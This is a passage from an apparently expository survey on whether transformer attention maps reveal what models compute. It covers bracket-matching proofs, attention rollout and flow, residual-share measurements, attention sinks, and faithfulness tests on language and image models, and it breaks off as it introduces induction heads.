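In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out what attention must look like for a two-layer transformer to solve the task. They assumed a "minimal first layer", whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. This strong assumption makes it harder to show that attention can vary a lot, because dropping the assumption can only add solutions.

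Their argument starts from the fact that a completed pair does not affect what comes next. After "([]" the next closing bracket must be ")", and the same is true after "([][]" or "([][][]". Inserting a matched pair must therefore not change the prediction.

In the second layer, a normalisation step rescales the last position's weighted sum of value vectors to a fixed length, so only the sum's direction matters. We can therefore ignore the division that makes the weights sum to 1 and treat a position with score $s$ and value vector $v$ as contributing $e^{s}v$.

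Suppose a string ends in a closing bracket and leaves at least one bracket open, and let $a$ be the sum of its contributions. If we insert $n$ copies of one matched pair, each contributing $p$ in total, the new sum is $a+np$, because the minimal first layer ensures that the insertions don't alter the vectors of the other brackets. If $p$ is not zero, $np$ outweighs $a$ once $n$ is large enough.

Suppose $a$ is (0, 3) when a round bracket is still open and (0, −3) when a square one is, and $p$ is (1, 0). With no inserted pairs, the rescaled sums are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are easy to tell apart. After 100 pairs they are about (1, 0.03) and (1, −0.03), and after 10,000 pairs they differ by only 0.0006. The feed-forward network that takes these sums as input is a continuous function, so its predictions for the two strings get closer as pairs are added, although the right answers remain different.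 A network that is right at every length must therefore have $p=0$. The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard result in computer science that also works by repeating part of a string.

To write the condition in symbols, let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its closing partner, and $x$ its vector for the last symbol. With $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for the second layer's query, key and value matrices, $p=0$ means

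$$e^{s(o,x)}\,W_V o+e^{s(c,x)}\,W_V c=0,\qquad s(z,x)=(W_K z)^{\top}W_Q x$$

(The normalisation also subtracts the mean from each vector, which I leave out here.)

The two value vectors, $W_V o$ and $W_V c$, do not depend on the last symbol. They can cancel for every last symbol only if they point in opposite directions and the ratio of their weights never changes. That ratio depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the difference must be the same for any two closing brackets $x$ and $y$ that leave something open:

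$$(o-c)^{\top}W_K^{\top}W_Q\,(x-y)=0$$

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They proved that it is necessary as long as no bracket's value vector vanishes in the normalisation. It is also sufficient in the sense that, if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, some choice of value vectors and feed-forward network makes the predictions correct at every length.

This constrains the attention map very little. For instance, an opening bracket can always get twice the weight of its partner if the partner's value vector is twice as long. The bracket that is still open does not need to get a large weight.

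Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for imperfectly trained networks, in which the imbalance must shrink in proportion to the length of the strings. But it requires the loss to be extremely close to the optimum, within about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for two bracket types, a depth limit of 4 and strings of 33 symbols, the shortest it covers. No ordinary training run gets that close, so the theorem is at most a guide to what trained networks do.

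### Uniform attention

The simplest way to satisfy the balance condition is to set the query and key matrices to zero. All scores are then zero, so each position attends equally to itself and everything before it. Each row of the map is an even grey and shows nothing about brackets. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with such maps can still solve the task at any length.

It works because the value vectors do what the attention weights do in the stack-like solution. Each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, and every closing bracket has the exact opposite of its partner's vector. For "([]", the sum is "round, depth 1" plus "square, depth 2" minus "square, depth 2", which leaves "round, depth 1". In a longer string, the sum contains every bracket still open along with its depth, which is all the information on the stack. The feed-forward network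 then picks out the deepest open bracket.

The first layer can also compute depth with uniform attention, because an average over all positions contains the shares of opening and closing brackets. This requires the starting symbol. Without it, one opening bracket and two in a row would have the same average despite their different depths, since both strings consist entirely of opening brackets. With it, the average contains one opening bracket per starting symbol for the first string and two for the second.

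When Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy exceeded 99%.

### Single weight matrices

Some researchers try to interpret a transformer from its weight matrices instead of its attention. Wen and colleagues also have a theorem about this approach. They show that, with high probability, a transformer with random weights can be made to closely approximate a narrower one with a quarter as many layers just by setting some of the random weights to zero.

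In the proof, half of the large network's layers imitate the target, and the other half pass their input on unchanged. These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any single matrix in the large network, there are two ways to prune the network that leave the same weights in that matrix but produce entirely different behaviour. Inspecting one matrix therefore cannot, in general, establish what a network does. But the theorem is about what is possible in pruned random networks, and does not show that the matrices of trained networks are uninformative.

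### What training produces

These results matter more because training doesn't always lead to stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on balanced strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All of the networks were at least 97% accurate at predicting a closing bracket from everything before it, but their second-layer attention maps were usually not stack-like.

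The maps also varied with the random values from which training started. To measure the variation between two maps, Wen and colleagues subtracted one from the other cell by cell, squared the differences and added them up. They averaged this over 40 random starts, using a string of four nested pairs of one type followed by four of the other:

| Maps compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with position information | 2.20 |
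| Standard training, without position information | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

The similar numbers do not show that the trained maps looked random. Random maps spread their weight over many positions, so two of them never differ much. Two maps that each concentrate a row's weight on a single position, but on different ones, differ by 2 in that row alone. On unfinished strings, the variation reached 11.92 with position information and 14.51 without it, because some networks attended mostly to the current symbol and others mostly to the start. In the third layer of three-layer networks, it was about 24, compared with 3.33 for random maps. These networks had developed definite patterns, but the patterns differed between networks.

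The figure of 0.24 is awkward for the theory because the balance theorem strictly covers only networks with a minimal first layer, and the attention maps of those networks hardly varied between random starts. Wen and colleagues suggest that constraining the first layer gives training less freedom. The maps did change with the learning rate and with how the first layer represented type and depth, and most of the maps were not stack-like. The theorem therefore explains why stack-like attention is unnecessary, but the large variation between starts appeared in networks it doesn't cover.

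This does not directly contradict Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose networks were larger and had four heads per layer. They needed only one head to point to the right bracket, and a readable pattern is more likely to appear among four heads than in a single one.

### Longer strings

On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long as those in training, the networks' accuracy was far from perfect. Wen and colleagues conclude that the networks had not correctly learned the bracket-matching algorithm. Their attention maps may therefore differ partly because they learned different approximations that agree on short strings. The proof about uniform attention is better evidence than the map comparison that networks following the same exact rule can have very different maps.

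Among networks with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more did worse on long strings. Wen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalised the network if its predictions for a string changed when they placed up to four nested bracket pairs in front of it. The imbalance fell and accuracy on long strings rose. In another experiment, with unfinished strings, the degree of imbalance no longer predicted accuracy, although the extra term still helped considerably.

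Later work also found that transformers often fail to learn the general rule in training. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), transformers of every size solved the task with one or two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4 at the training lengths, but had limited success on longer strings. With one bracket type and no depth limit, a simple counting program that needs only uniform attention works at every length. Yet only one of the 27 configurations tried produced a network that still worked at 256 symbols, and it did so from only one of five random starts.

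### Readable patterns that a network need not use

Attention can also look meaningful when the task does not require it. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe training transformers to copy strings of brackets, outputting at each position the symbol already there. A network can do this without attention because the residual connection carries each symbol forward. Yet in a four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets and another to particular bracket types. Someone who saw only the maps might conclude that the network was analysing the brackets.

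In another copying network, some heads attended from each position to itself, which does help with copying, so not every readable pattern was misleading. The argument is also based on what copying requires, and disabling the heads would test more directly whether the networks used them.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did intervene on attention, and found a more complicated relationship between patterns and rules. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of one bracket type were balanced. In every training string, either the brackets were properly nested or the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Li and colleagues then ran a shifted test on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but are not properly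 nested. All networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but on the shifted test some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule.

The networks' attention maps on ordinary strings helped to predict which networks would follow the nesting rule on the shifted test. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Such an excess of closing brackets always means that the string is badly nested. Networks with these heads were more likely to follow the rule.

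Li and colleagues then forced all heads to attend uniformly. Accuracy on the shifted test fell in networks whose heads consistently favoured the positions with too many closing brackets, as expected if those heads helped to apply the rule. But accuracy rose in networks with heads that favoured either these positions or the others, depending on how the string ended. This second kind of head was a sign that a network followed the nesting rule, but it interfered with the rule. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so an ablation on ordinary data would not have revealed most of these effects.

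An attention map can thus be evidence of a rule even if the attention pattern does not carry out that rule. However, Li and colleagues could establish the connection between maps and rules only because they had many networks and a shifted test that revealed each network's rule.

### Looking at the whole network

Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that examine one component at a time. They do not reject attempts to work out how the parts of a particular network operate together, which usually involve interventions. They accept that readable attention patterns can occur, but their results suggest that these may be infrequent. They also note that earlier studies of language models disagreed about whether heads with readable patterns matter more than others. When researchers disabled single heads and left the rest unchanged, the most important ones were mostly not readable.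 But most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions when researchers removed many heads and let the others adapt.

One such attempt succeeded on a simple version of the bracket task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained transformers into programs in a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They removed the parts of each program that had little effect on its output, and accepted the simplified program only if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

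For one bracket type and a maximum depth of 4, the program had four lines. It used uniform attention to find the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and starting symbols, then applied thresholds. For example, it allowed a closing bracket if there had been more opening than closing brackets, and allowed the string to end if the numbers were equal. This is close to the uniform solution that Wen and colleagues proved possible, although one bracket type requires only counting. The programs for depths 2 and 12 used variants of the same algorithm, but were somewhat more complicated and gave opening and closing brackets different weights.

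Huang and colleagues could extract programs from only some of the networks. On 14 simple formal languages, networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols still worked on strings of 51 to 150, and the method produced a program for 9 of these languages. It produced none for the three languages on which the networks failed at longer lengths.

Even a successful extraction may not be the only possible account of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found in its experiments that several subsets of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single subset could have several interpretations.

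## Combining attention across layers and heads

The bracket networks had only a few layers, so a researcher could look at every map. BERT and current language models produce far too many maps to inspect one by one, so researchers usually pick one layer or merge all the maps into one. A map from a late layer is hard to interpret because its columns no longer stand for single words. Merging can correct for this, but it requires assumptions about how information moves through the network, and measurements contradict some of those assumptions.

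### Positions that hold more than one word

Only the first layer's map shows attention between individual input tokens. From the second layer on, the model attends to vectors that already mix information from several tokens, although the map still labels each one with the original token at its position.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information across tokens. They ran 408 sentence pairs through the model and calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to a small change in each input token. The input token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. It usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

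But when Brunner and colleagues fitted a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input tokens, it still picked the right token from the sentence 93% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to label a late column with its original word, even though that word is only part of the information at that position.

### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest way to reduce the number of maps is to average the heads in a layer. Suppose one head gives the two tokens of a text the weights (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). The average, (0.5, 0.5), suggests that the layer weights both tokens equally, although each head puts most of its weight on one token.

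Some researchers instead take the largest weight over the heads. That gives (0.9, 0.9), which still shows that each token got strong attention from some head. But the weights no longer sum to 1, and the result would look the same if one head had attended to token 1 and another to token 2 for unrelated purposes. Averaging over many inputs, such as chess games, loses detail in a similar way.

Another problem with averaging over layers is that it ignores the mixing, because it adds up the weights in a column from every layer as if that position held the same thing throughout.

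### Attention rollout and attention flow

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two methods that trace attention back to the input tokens. Both average each layer's attention maps over heads and include the residual connections.

For attention rollout, let $A_l$ be the averaged map of layer $l$ and $V_l$ the content of all positions before that layer. If attention simply added other positions' content in proportion to the weights, the layer would compute

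$$V_{l+1}=V_l+A_lV_l=(A_l+I)\,V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping what it has. Halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again, so each layer becomes $0.5A_l+0.5I$. Rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer to the first:

$$R=(0.5A_L+0.5I)\cdots(0.5A_2+0.5I)(0.5A_1+0.5I)$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the weights of all routes from a token to an output position, where a route's weight is the product of the shares along it.

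A network with two tokens and two layers shows what difference this makes. In layer 1, position 1 attends (0.1, 0.9) and position 2 attends (0, 1). In layer 2, position 2 attends (0.9, 0.1). Someone who looks only at the second layer would conclude that position 2 relies on token 1. But position 1 had already given most of its attention to token 2, so some of what it passes on may come from there. With the residual connections included, layer 1 becomes

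$$0.5A_1+0.5I=\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the row for position 2 in layer 2 becomes (0.45, 0.55). Multiplying the row by the matrix gives 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0 ≈ 0.25 for token 1 and 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 1 ≈ 0.75 for token 2. The raw map points to token 1, while rollout attributes three quarters of the result to token 2.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities. For each token separately, it finds the largest amount that could flow between that token and the output position. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe split its capacity. In the example, token 1 gets 0.45. Token 2 gets 0.45 through position 1 and 0.55 through position 2, a total of 1. The two results sum to more than 1 because each is calculated as if no other token were using the network.

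Flow is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

### The subject-verb test

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where people know which word should matter. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The transformer they trained had six layers of eight heads each and was right 96% of the time. It based its answer on the final vector of a classification marker added to the sentence.

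To measure importance independently of attention, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking by this change with the ranking by the marker's attention. These are the average rank correlations over 2,000 test sentences:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
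| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods did far better than raw attention. They also helped explain some of the network's mistakes. In one sentence it got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject, and making that noun singular flipped the answer.

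The row for raw attention supports the idea that mixing makes attention less reliable. Attention was a good guide in layer 1, where each position still held its own token, but useless in layers 2 to 4. The row also makes the gain from rollout look smaller, since the raw map from layer 1 alone scored 0.69, almost as high as the 0.71 from multiplying all six maps.

The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 must come entirely from the rank of the marker, a single non-word token. In that layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by adding a half share for the marker itself, which leaves the order of all other tokens unchanged. Correlations over short sentences are evidently very sensitive to how one treats such tokens.

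With gradients as the measure of importance, the last-layer correlations were closer together: 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained to judge film reviews, they were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 over 100 sentences. Combining the layers helped a little there, but all three maps correlated only weakly with the gradients. The good results thus come from a small network on a task where one word usually determines the answer.

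Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout and flow as approximations that make many simplifying assumptions. They warn that both will favour the earliest tokens in models that read from left to right, because more positions can attend to those tokens. Most current language models work this way.

### When little content moves

Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of information transferred, but a large weight on a short value vector transfers very little. Suppose that in the two-token example, the layer 1 value vector at position 2 is almost zero. Position 1 attends to position 2 with a weight of 0.9 but receives almost no information from it, while the residual connection preserves the information from token 1. When layer 2 attends to position 1, that position therefore contains almost only information from token 1.

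If we keep rollout's half share for the residual connection, token 1 should now get about 0.45 of the result instead of 0.25. The raw map of layer 2 also correctly showed that the layer's attention gathered mostly information from token 1. Rollout gives (0.25, 0.75) in both cases because it doesn't use the value vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vectors that BERT's heads move around and found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, whereas the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. No combination of attention maps can show this effect, because the maps don't include vector lengths.

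### The strength of the residual connection

Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this assumption. They split the output of each attention layer exactly into one vector per input position, including the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows it. They then compared the length of everything that came from other positions with the length of what came from the position itself. Their results on Wikipedia text show how much the answer depends on what one includes:

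| What the calculation includes | Share from other positions, BERT | Share from other positions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half for the residual (as in rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

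In BERT and its later variant RoBERTa, each attention layer changes a position much less than rollout assumes. The residual connection carries much longer vectors than the heads produce, and normalisation reduces the heads' contribution a little further. The share also varied in BERT from 1.3% to 61.3%, depending on the layer and token, so replacing rollout's 0.5 with another fixed number would not fully solve the problem.

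The error compounds over layers. If a position keeps 81% of its own content in each of 12 layers, the measured share, roughly 8% of the original content never leaves the position. If it keeps 51%, as in rollout, only about 0.03% stays. Under rollout, a typical piece of information would also pass through attention about six times in 12 layers, compared with about twice under the measured share.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the sensitivity measurements, in which a token's own share was below a third after just one layer. Brunner and colleagues measured the influence of every other token separately and added up the sizes, while the 2021 study measured the size of their combined contribution, in which opposing vectors cancel. Brunner and colleagues also included the feed-forward network. In both studies, mixing builds up with depth, but how much of a late position still "belongs"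 to its own token depends on how it is measured.

### Feed-forward networks and negative effects

A map of how positions interact can be wrong if it leaves out the feed-forward networks, even though each network processes one position at a time. The vector a network receives already contains contributions from several tokens, and the network can strengthen some and remove others. For example, if token 1 contributes (2, 0) and token 2 contributes (0, −3), the position holds (2, −3), and token 2 has the larger share. If the next step sets negative numbers to zero, as a common type of network does, the result is (2, 0), which contains nothing from token 2.

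In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended their length measurements to the feed-forward step. Because this step is not linear, they used a gradient method to divide its output among the inputs. They found that feed-forward networks changed which tokens counted most, particularly in certain layers, and often strengthened connections between pieces of the same word or between words that form a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalisation around the networks then weakened many of these effects, so a map based on the feed-forward step alone would also be misleading.

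Rollout and flow scores are never negative, like the attention weights they are computed from, so neither method can show that a token counted against the answer or that two contributions cancelled. The scores also don't depend on which answer is being explained. If an image classifier gives similar probabilities to "cat" and "dog", rollout produces the same map for both.

### Weights that the output does not determine

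Even within a single head, part of the attention pattern may have no effect. Suppose three positions have the one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6, which is also 2. The first map emphasises the outer positions and the second emphasises the middle one, but the rest of the network receives the same number. The weights are therefore not identifiable, meaning that we cannot work them out from the output even if we know the value vectors.

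Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text is long enough, a transformer's attention weights can change without affecting the output of the attention head. For a text of $n$ tokens, a row of attention has $n$ weights. If the value vectors have $d$ entries, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d$ equations on the weights, and making them sum to 1 imposes one more. When $n$ is larger than $d+1$, the weights can therefore change in at least $n-d-1$ independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax makes all weights positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, which leaves at least 63 such directions for a text of 128 tokens.

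This is stricter than the 2019 result on text classifiers, where different attention weights gave nearly the same final answer. Here the head's output is identical, so everything the network computes from it is identical too.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains effective attention. In BERT, it equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two correlate less as texts get longer. The large weights on the separator marker in the middle layers disappeared from effective attention, as did the peaks on punctuation in the last layers. Measurements of vector length had also indicated that attention to the separator has little effect on the output, and the agreement between the two methods makes this conclusion more convincing.

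Effective attention weights can be negative, and a row of them need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that avoids both problems.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof leaves out how a head computes its weights. The weights come from queries and keys, which limits the values they can take, and in the study, identifiability depended heavily on the size of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to the alternative weights for text classifiers.

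The objection limits the claim that a trained network could just as well have had other weights. But the attention map still fails as an explanation, because the part that effective attention removes doesn't affect the output, however the head produced that part.

### Attention sinks

Sinks, positions that get much attention but contribute little, are the most visible problem in combining a current language model's attention maps. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In image transformers, sinks tend to be background patches.

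Multiplying maps makes sinks much worse. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that rollout assigns to it and gains more at every layer. Suppose every other position gives the first position 60% of its attention in each layer. After halving for the residual connection, each layer moves 30% of the remaining share to the first position. After 32 layers, all other positions together have $0.7^{32}$ of the total, or about 0.001%. *ASAP* (2026), which uses sinks to decide which image patches a model can skip, describes this process as a Markov chain in which the sink accumulates the mass.

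Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, observed the result in several language models. Rollout maps for different texts looked much the same, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. To separate the useful part from the rest, they expanded the product of matrices. Leaving aside the factors of one half, two layers give

$$(A_2+I)(A_1+I)=I+(A_1+A_2)+A_2A_1$$

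The terms correspond to information that passes through attention zero, one or two times. With more layers, the terms can still be grouped by the number of passes. The group for a single pass equals the average over layers, apart from a constant factor.

They then trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from, using maps from several models, and tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, the classifier identified the text for 27.9% of rollout maps, 52.6% of maps of one attention step, and 76.5% of maps of three steps. Sinks grew stronger as the number of steps increased. The attention weights therefore contained information about the text, but rollout obscured it by including routes with many steps. Measurements of the residual connection in BERT suggest that these long routes contribute less than rollout assumes.

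Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything useful. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that their value vectors are close to zero. The study removed sinks among the image patches of models that process both images and text. In models with full attention, the weight moved to the text sink instead of the object in question. This changed the attention map, but the answers stayed nearly the same. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that describes the sink as a way of doing nothing, but also a recent analysis arguing that it holds global information and shapes the output.

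In left-to-right models that begin every text with the same start marker, that marker is a common sink. It can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same for every text. The model may still use that vector as a constant, but when rollout puts 99% of its weight on the marker, the map contains almost no information about which words the model used.

### Tests on language models

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested rollout on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered 350 questions about short passages, and the researchers checked whether each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. A perfect ranking would score 1. Rollout scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for a random ranking and 0.565 for a method that traces relevance backwards through the network.

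The paper's own method, which uses only attention weights, scored 0.601. In each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives an input token from the position producing the answer. It then multiplies each token's maximum weights across layers, so a token scores highly only if it gets strong attention in most layers. Averaging over heads instead of taking the maximum lowered the score only to 0.570, so averaging explains little of rollout's failure. The main cause seems to be multiplying whole matrices.

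This is a little surprising, because the new method ignores mixing between positions and treats each one as its original token in every layer. It may work because positions keep most of their own content from one layer to the next, as they do in BERT. Highlighting the right answer in the passage is also closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. When the researchers hid the highest-ranked words from the model, rollout beat random scores, but by much less than the two best methods did.

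The cross-model study *Surrogate Fidelity*, from June 2026, gives a more pessimistic result for attention in general. It compared five Llama and Qwen models on 3,270 yes/no questions with passages. For every sentence in the prompt, the researchers recorded the attention it got and how much deleting it shifted the model between "yes" and "no". They report agreement as r², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for:

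| Way of combining attention | Agreement between models' attention (median r²) | One model's attention against another's deletion effects (median r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.904 | 0.005 |
| Maximum | 0.859 | 0.003 |
| Rollout | 0.861 | 0.003 |

The models attended to nearly the same sentences, but their attention was almost no help in predicting the effect of deleting a sentence. On the study's other benchmarks, the corresponding figures for deletion effects were higher but never much above 0.05. Agreement between attention maps is therefore very weak evidence that two models reach their answers in the same way. The agreement may partly reflect patterns that have little to do with the question, such as attention to the start of the prompt.

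However, the low figures do not quite show that attention is unrelated to importance, because they compare one model's attention with the deletion effects in another, and those effects agreed between models only at a median r² of 0.399. As defined in the study, the effects also have a sign, so a sentence that strongly supports "yes" and one that strongly supports "no" have opposite effects, though both could merit heavy attention. A fairer test would compare attention with the size of the effect within the same model. In Huang and Chan's removal tests, which are closer to that, last-layer attention often did better than random scores. Even so, 0.005 is so far below 0.399 that differences between models cannot fully explain the gap.

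The same study found that average and maximum attention were fairly similar, with an r² between about 0.67 and 0.96. Rollout was almost unrelated to either, with an r² of at most 0.054. Two people could therefore produce very different maps from the same model's weights, and both might call the result "the attention map".

### Tests on images

Rollout has done better on some images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied networks that find manufacturing faults. One dataset contains wafer maps, small grids that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. The other, MVTec AD, contains photographs of objects and materials such as metal nuts and carpet.

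They blanked out pixels in the order given by each heat map, starting with the most important, and averaged the model's confidence in its original answer over the whole process. A lower score is better, because confidence should collapse early if the map has found the right pixels. For the same kind of image transformer, the scores were:

| Method | Wafer maps | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
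| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

RISE covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records which parts were visible when the model was confident, without using the model's internals. On both datasets, rollout did better than last-layer attention but worse than RISE. On the wafer maps, rollout did much better than a random order of pixels, which scored 0.480. RISE has some advantage here because it covers up pixels much as the test does.

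The result depends on how one removes a pixel. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, rollout's score on the wafer maps rose from 0.221 to 0.693 for the model they retested. Rollout on this transformer had clearly beaten a gradient method on three other networks, but after the change it did worse than two of them. Jia and colleagues argue that blanking makes more sense for wafer maps, where zero simply means background, and that blurring may leave part of a defect visible. This is reasonable, but it limits the favourable result to blanking on wafer maps.

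On the photographs, rollout's maps overlapped more with the real defects than those from any other combination of network and method, so an engineer would probably have found them the most convincing. But removing the pixels rollout ranked highest affected the model's confidence less than the same test did with any of the gradient maps for the other networks. A map can evidently mark a defect correctly without marking what the model relied on.

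Weighting the heads helps somewhat. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) gave more weight to heads whose attention had a larger gradient for the predicted class, then applied rollout. On a collection of small photographs, this improved all four measures. The deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 12.17 to about 10.6, though a method using only gradients did better still, at 10.09.

Rollout can't be applied to many newer image models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on seven image transformers and found that rollout was defined for only one. The other six lack an attention map that connects a single classification token to the whole image. On the one model where rollout worked, its maps were stable under small changes to the image but located objects poorly.

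### Uses that remain

Rollout is still useful for deciding what to test. It needs only one pass through the model, while RISE needs thousands, and on wafer maps it found influential pixels far more often than chance. A researcher can use it to pick parts of the input, test whether removing them changes the answer, and compare the result with removing an equal number of random parts. This is worth doing only if rollout has first been shown to beat a random order on the same model. It barely did for left-to-right language models finding answers in a passage, so for those models the maximum over heads or a map of only a few attention steps is a better starting point.

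Combined maps can also be used to describe a text rather than explain a model's answer, in which case it doesn't matter whether the model relies on the patterns in them. Liang and colleagues showed that their maps contain enough information to predict which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. They also trained a small add-on network on maps from a Llama model to name the relation between two things mentioned in a text. Given maps from Qwen2-1.5B without further training, the network was right 34.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% when Qwen2-1.5B did the task unaided.

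## Induction heads: an attention pattern tested by intervention

Some readable attention patterns belong to a mechanism that the model uses. The best-known example is the induction head, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers had already found readable heads in BERT by looking at attention maps. For induction heads, they also examined the weights behind the pattern, changed the architecture and disabled the heads.

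### Grammar in BERT's heads

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) checked whether any of BERT's 144 heads follow grammatical relations. They used newspaper sentences with annotated grammar and took the word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for always picking the word two places to the left. Another head linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the best fixed distance. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beat a fixed distance (70.4% to 70.2%), and no single head did well on grammar as a whole.

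With so many heads, one might match a relation by luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a control that makes this unlikely. In a larger BERT with 384 heads, the best head linked verbs and objects correctly 86.4% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the best head in the same network with random weights. When they tried to build complete sentence structures from single heads, the results were little better than those of a rule that links every word to its neighbour.

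So some heads carry information about grammar. But neither study could establish whether BERT's predictions depended on that information, because neither removed or altered a head. Readable patterns alone are not enough to show this, since the bracket-copying networks had readable patterns that their task did not require. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions.

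Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, intervened on a translation model. They put a gate on each of the 48 heads in the half of the model that reads the English sentence, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of these heads lowered the model's score on translation into Russian by only 0.15 BLEU. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word or a grammatical partner were among the last removed.

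This is good evidence that those heads mattered. However, closing a gate removes everything a head does, and the rest of the encoder could adapt in the meantime. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a head was useful because of its grammatical pattern. Showing that would require explaining how the pattern arises and what the head does with it.

### The induction rule

The induction rule is to predict "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier. For example, after the tokens "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt", the rule predicts "Sally". Elhage and colleagues found heads that follow this rule in small transformers with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. Two heads in successive layers carry out the rule together.

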